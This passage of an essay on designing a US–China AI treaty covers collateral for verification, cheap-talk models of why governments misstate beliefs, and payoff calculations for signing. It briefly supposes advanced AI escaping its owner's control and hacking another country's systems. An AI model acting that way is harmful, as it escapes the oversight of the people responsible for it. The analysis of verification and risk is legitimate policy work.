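The bet fails if the first clear sign of a fast takeoff is the other side's victory. The worried government would have been right but could collect nothing, because no court or creditor can enforce a debt against a state with a decisive advantage. The clause therefore has to take effect on earlier evidence, such as a test result from declared models, while both governments can still refuse each other's demands.

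People who bet on the end of the world have the same problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, bet on whether AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan, the sceptic, paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here. In an AI treaty, the sceptical government could likewise hand over something valuable when it signed and get it back if the treaty ended without a trigger.

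### What a government could hand over in advance

Inspection equipment installed in advance, such as Cankaya's devices, is the most obvious security. The two countries could keep copies of the devices' digital fingerprints in a third country. These would show whether the host later altered its records, but inspectors would still need the original data, which the host would hold.

So installed equipment makes a refusal easy to see but does not prevent it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear plants and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew at once and had almost four years to respond, but they failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. A covert AI project might leave them only months or days to respond.

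A deposit in a neutral bank would give the host a reason to comply. In the example, if the deposit is more than 17, the host loses less by admitting inspectors than by forfeiting the money. That would be enough to persuade a government that wants to protect ordinary secrets. It would have much less effect on a government that expects a decisive gain, and none if that government could force the bank to return the money after it won.

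Chips would be better collateral than money because a project needs them to win. Each government could keep some of its declared chips in a third country, where neutral guards would switch them off if it refused the inspections. A government that refused would lose computing power immediately, before it could turn a lead into dominance. But the guards could not switch off a hidden cluster, and a cheat could prepare for the shutdown by diverting more chips to it. Armies also would not agree to keep abroad the chips they depend on.

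The governments could also divide the inspections into stages so that less depends on any one promise. Suppose four successive triggers each open more sites, and a government loses secrets worth 5 each time. It cannot recover lost secrets by leaving, so at each stage it compares only the next 5 with the 3 it gains from the treaty. If it thinks further triggers are unlikely, a deposit of just over 2 is enough to keep it in. But a fast takeoff could pass all four triggers before inspectors had finished installing equipment for the first.

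None of these securities would reliably stop a government that already had a nearly decisive project hidden. They would be most useful earlier, when a government might refuse inspectors merely to protect its secrets. A sceptical government that sincerely sees only a 5% chance of the trigger, and means to admit inspectors if it comes, would give up little more than the use of its deposit while the treaty lasts.

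## Why states may misstate their beliefs about AI: the US–China case

The conditional treaty worked in theory because both governments stated their forecasts honestly. Real negotiators would know only what the other side claimed to believe. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI several times in 2026, but their public statements reveal little about how decisive either government thinks a hidden project would be.

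### Three summits and an alert channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Before the Washington summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Those talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

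The summit produced a government dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up the warning channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that Beijing writes "AI" and the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's new name for the same technology. American officials now use the term for AI of any kind, so their using it no longer implies that they expect machines far beyond the best humans.

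The channel's purpose is still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

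After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the announcement, along with new American limits that week on China's access to advanced chips. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control but mentions no military agreement. A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

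None of these announcements limits the training of AI models or lets either country inspect the other.

### What each government has said about the stakes

Bessent made the strongest American statement on 8 September, when he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

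These remarks suggest that Bessent thinks a Chinese lead would be decisive. But he was talking about an open race between two national industries. He did not say whether he believes a small hidden project could have the same effect, and a detection requirement depends on that belief.

Xi has talked mostly about safety. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. These statements don't show whether Xi expects the first country with very advanced AI to dominate the rest. They could come from a government that fears an American monopoly or from one that mainly wants to look responsible.

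More specific claims about Beijing's beliefs come from outsiders. Delaney's estimate of how likely China is to fear an American superintelligence is one analyst's judgment. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. The answer suggests some Chinese specialists associate arms control with losing, but one unnamed person cannot speak for the government. Amodei, who warns of Chinese military dominance, does not speak for Washington either.

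Neither president has shown much interest in slowing down. Both rejected calls from the American technology industry to do so, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

### Why honest claims are hard to believe

The political scientist James Fearon explained the underlying problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is that each knows things the other doesn't, such as how strong its army is or how much it would risk. Neither can solve this by telling the other what it knows, because a weaker or less determined state would make the same claims to get better terms.

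A state may also hide its strength. One of Fearon's cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while the Japanese thought they had about an even chance. Japan could not easily correct the mistake, because Russia had reason to doubt its word, and revealing its plans as proof would have helped Russia prepare. A government with an efficient new way to train AI would face the same problem, because proving that it had the method might reveal it.

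Fearon also argued that rational leaders with the same information should not disagree about who would win, although he allowed that they might if the question was complex enough. Whether an AI advantage would be decisive is such a question. Laboratories have secrets that bear on it, including the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, but experts also disagree about what the public evidence means. Complete honesty would therefore reduce the disagreement between the two governments but not end it.

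The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much a speaker can convey when any claim is equally easy to make and nobody can check it. In their model, the speaker knows a number and the listener chooses an action based on what the speaker says. If both want the same action, the speaker can report the number exactly. If the speaker wants a somewhat higher action than the listener does, the listener will discount any precise figure, and the speaker can convey only a rough range.

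Suppose a government tells a rival how likely it thinks secret AI gains are to be decisive, and the rival then decides how much inspection to accept. The rival would match the strictness of inspection to the government's true estimate, but the government wants a standard that is stricter by a fixed amount, b. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, every estimate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and each side's loss rises with the square of the gap between the chosen standard and the one it wants. The government can then credibly convey only which of at most N ranges its estimate falls in, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

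| Difference in interests (b) | Ranges the speaker can convey |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 13%, 13–47%, above 47% |
| 0.10 | Below 30%, above 30% |
| 0.25 or more | None |

When b is 0.10, the rival responds to a "low" claim as if the government's credence were 15%, and to a "high" claim as if it were 65%. A government whose credence is exactly 30% wants the rival to act on 40%, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the two claims. Any government above 30% makes the "high" claim. A government at 35% therefore makes the same claim as one at 95%, although under the earlier negotiation table the first should want medium verification and the second strict.

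Real talks last for years, and a government caught exaggerating may find it harder to persuade anyone later. Even so, the model is a good reason not to infer a precise belief from a phrase like "nothing else would matter". It also explains why a warning channel was easier to agree on than inspections. Both countries would want to hear about an AI system that had escaped its owner's control, so their interests are close. Those interests would diverge if the system belonged to one country and had broken into the other's computers, since its owner might want to play down the damage.

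### Who gains from which claim

Bessent ranks the United States first in AI and China second. The table shows how a leader and a follower could each gain by misstating how decisive secret AI gains would be.

| Aim | Claim | Leader's reason | Follower's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the other side | Secret gains would be decisive | Find a hidden effort to catch up | Learn the leader's methods |
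| Avoid inspection at home | Secret gains would be ordinary | Protect those methods | Hide how far behind it is |
| Delay an agreement | The evidence is too unclear | Extend the lead | Catch up before signing |
| Conceal a project | Secret gains would be ordinary | Avoid sabotage | Keep monitoring loose |

A follower that wants to buy chips has another reason to understate the stakes, because the leader has a weaker case for export controls if AI is an ordinary commercial technology. If the follower later wants inspections, it might start emphasizing the stakes even though its beliefs haven't changed.

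Governments may also want to inspect others without being inspected themselves. They can try to justify this by claiming that a secret project would be decisive and that only the other side would build one. American officials could point to China's secrecy, and Chinese officials could point to America's stated wish to stay ahead.

Overstating the stakes can backfire. If the leading state tells its rival that second place means subjection, the rival has a reason to race harder or start a covert project. Understating the stakes can also backfire, because a government that has spent years calling secret AI gains ordinary will struggle to justify strict inspections when it wants them.

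### Exaggeration for audiences at home

Some of these statements may be meant for domestic audiences rather than the other government. Bessent made the September remark at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative American news site. Trump has given similar warnings, aimed largely at Americans who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. State lawmakers were proposing such restrictions at a record pace. Warning voters that China might win can help persuade them to accept a data centre nearby, whatever the speaker believes about takeoff speed.

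A chipmaker that wants to export gains if officials think a Chinese lead in AI would be harmless, while a laboratory that wants protection from Chinese competitors gains if they think it would be fatal. Either company may be sincere, as Teller may have been when he used the problem of hidden nuclear tests to argue against a test ban.

Officials within one government can disagree too. AsiaOne reports that in November Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on chip restrictions. A Chinese analyst reading American statements would have to decide which official mattered. Chinese ministries and laboratories presumably also exaggerate to win money and influence, but outsiders see less of those arguments.

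Talk aimed at voters can still affect negotiations. A president who has said for years that losing the AI race would be catastrophic will find it hard to defend a treaty that tolerates some undetected cheating, even if advisers think doing so is safe.

### Whether either side would join

As Daley points out, a leading state that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring. With monitoring in place, its rival would know when the decisive run had begun and could respond by racing harder or sabotaging the project. Trump has expressed a milder version of this reluctance. In September he said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

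The chance that AI escapes everyone's control could persuade the country leading the race to sign a treaty. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, and losing it or losing control of AI is worth −100. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race that stays under control, racing is worth 60 to it before it considers the risk of losing control. A treaty that slows both sides and preserves part of the lead is worth 30, so the leader will sign only if it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 19%.

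The treaty leaves the follower in second place, an outcome the follower values at −30. If it accepted the leader's estimate of the odds, it would expect −60 from racing and would sign. But if it privately thinks its chance of winning is 40%, racing is worth −20, and it will sign only if it puts the danger above 12.5%. Both governments may stay out of the treaty because each is optimistic about winning. Each also has reason to exaggerate that optimism, since a government that seems content to race can ask for better terms.

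*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. In the paper's example, if permanence lowered the value of second place from −30 to −60, China would sign only if it put the danger above 50%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

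The most obvious thing to restrict is the supply of chips and rented computing power. If that cut China's chance of winning the race from 40% to 25%, China would sign a treaty once it estimated the danger at above 20%. The logic is sound, within limits, because any given treaty looks better when racing is less attractive.

But the pressure also makes a race more attractive to the United States. If it raised Washington's confidence from 80% to 90%, Washington would sign only if it estimated the danger at above 28%, instead of 19%. China might reasonably suspect that the United States would keep the advantage and lose interest in the deal. Washington can trade throttling for restraint only if it is willing to lift the throttling, and it made no such offer with the restrictions it announced in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

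China may also need American chips less than those making the threat assume. Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own chips, though he thinks those are probably many years behind. Beijing has reason to hide any shortage to make the threat look weak. Harsher restrictions would also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are among the hardest to find when verifying a later treaty.

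The US and China can both apply trade pressure. Ng reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and according to Seth, Bessent warned in June that any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" would bring retaliation. China could likewise retaliate against throttling. Even if China signed an agreement under pressure, it might start a covert project to escape second place, so monitoring would have to be stricter than for a willing partner.

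### Backing a claim with money

A claim is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't believe it would refuse. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that American leaders expect secret AI gains to be decisive. Suppose also that leaders who expect this would give a warning like Bessent's 90% of the time, while leaders who don't would give it 60% of the time because it is useful at home. Hearing the warning should then raise Beijing's estimate only to 39%. If the warning required a sacrifice that only 10% of sceptical governments would accept, the estimate would rise to 79%.

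Few AI investments are strong evidence of what a government believes about AI. Chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence than a speech, but a government might impose them just to protect a commercial lead. Building data centres makes sense even if AI is only a profitable industry, and it also makes a rival more afraid of losing.

Spending on verification equipment or on defences against AI cyberattacks would threaten nobody, and it would be worth more to a government that feared a rival's secret project. But a government with its own secret project might also buy the defences to protect itself from retaliation and the equipment to look trustworthy. Such spending can therefore show that a government takes AI seriously, but not whether it intends to cheat.

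### Accepting the same inspections

A government that exaggerates the stakes of secret AI gains so that it can inspect its rival will be more careful if every demand also applies to itself. Concern about having to accept the same inspections led American officials to give up on "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections. If the United States wanted access to every Chinese site with 10,000 H100s, it would have to open its own, including any at military bases. An offer to do so would be good evidence that it was worried about secret gains.

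Equal rules don't put both states at equal risk, though. The leader has more valuable methods to lose, while the more secretive state has more secrets unrelated to AI. Each could propose rules that look fair but mainly hurt the other. Reciprocity also wouldn't expose a government that was confident inspectors would never find its hidden site. That government could demand strict inspections, open all its declared data centres and appear more sincere than an honest government that refused to risk its secrets.

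### Letting each side choose its terms

Economists often learn what people believe by offering them a choice. A treaty could offer each government two packages. Under the first, it admits inspectors to small and military sites immediately and loses secrets worth 10. Under the second, it accepts only light inspections but must pay 60 if declared AI models reach an agreed trigger. A government that sees a 5% chance of the trigger expects to pay 3 under the second package and will choose it. One that sees a 40% chance expects to pay 24 and will choose the inspectors. A government will prefer the inspectors if it puts the chance above about 17%.

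The menu is meant to reveal what each government expects, unlike the conditional treaty, which both accepted as a bet. It works if both expect to meet their obligations. A government with a promising covert project might expect AI to advance quickly and still choose the second package, which would make it indistinguishable from a sincere sceptic. It might do so because it thought it would win before anyone could enforce its obligations, or because it planned to keep its declared models below the trigger.

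Even an honest government may not want to reveal its beliefs. If Beijing's choice showed that it thought a fast takeoff unlikely, Washington could use that in the next round of talks by offering easy promises about a future that China did not expect. To prevent this, a government might choose the more burdensome package and so hide its beliefs. A neutral body could keep the choices secret, but each government would soon notice whether inspectors had arrived.

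### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Governments could write rules for "the leader" and "the follower" without naming either country. If neither knows which it will be, both have good reason to agree on fair terms. Suppose the rules subject whichever country is ahead to closer monitoring, which leaves it 20 points worse off and the other country 30 points better off. A country will accept if it thinks its chance of being ahead is below 60%, without having to say how decisive AI will be.

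Some limits are acceptable because they burden a leader and a follower about equally. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations. That may be why the agreement was possible, but it also included few requirements that either country could check. An outsider can see that an army has launched an attack, but not whether an officer weighed the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

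Limits on training are harder to agree on because the United States already thinks it is ahead. With an 80% chance of leading, it would expect to lose 10 from the monitoring rule and would refuse. The governments could postpone the rule until the lead was less certain. If the United States thought it had only a 55% chance of leading in ten years, it would expect to gain 2.5 and might sign.

That delay is useful only if AI progresses slowly enough for states to wait. A government that expects the first clear lead to be permanent will expect the race to end during ten years without monitoring. The leader will want to keep its freedom during those years, while the follower will want protection before they begin.
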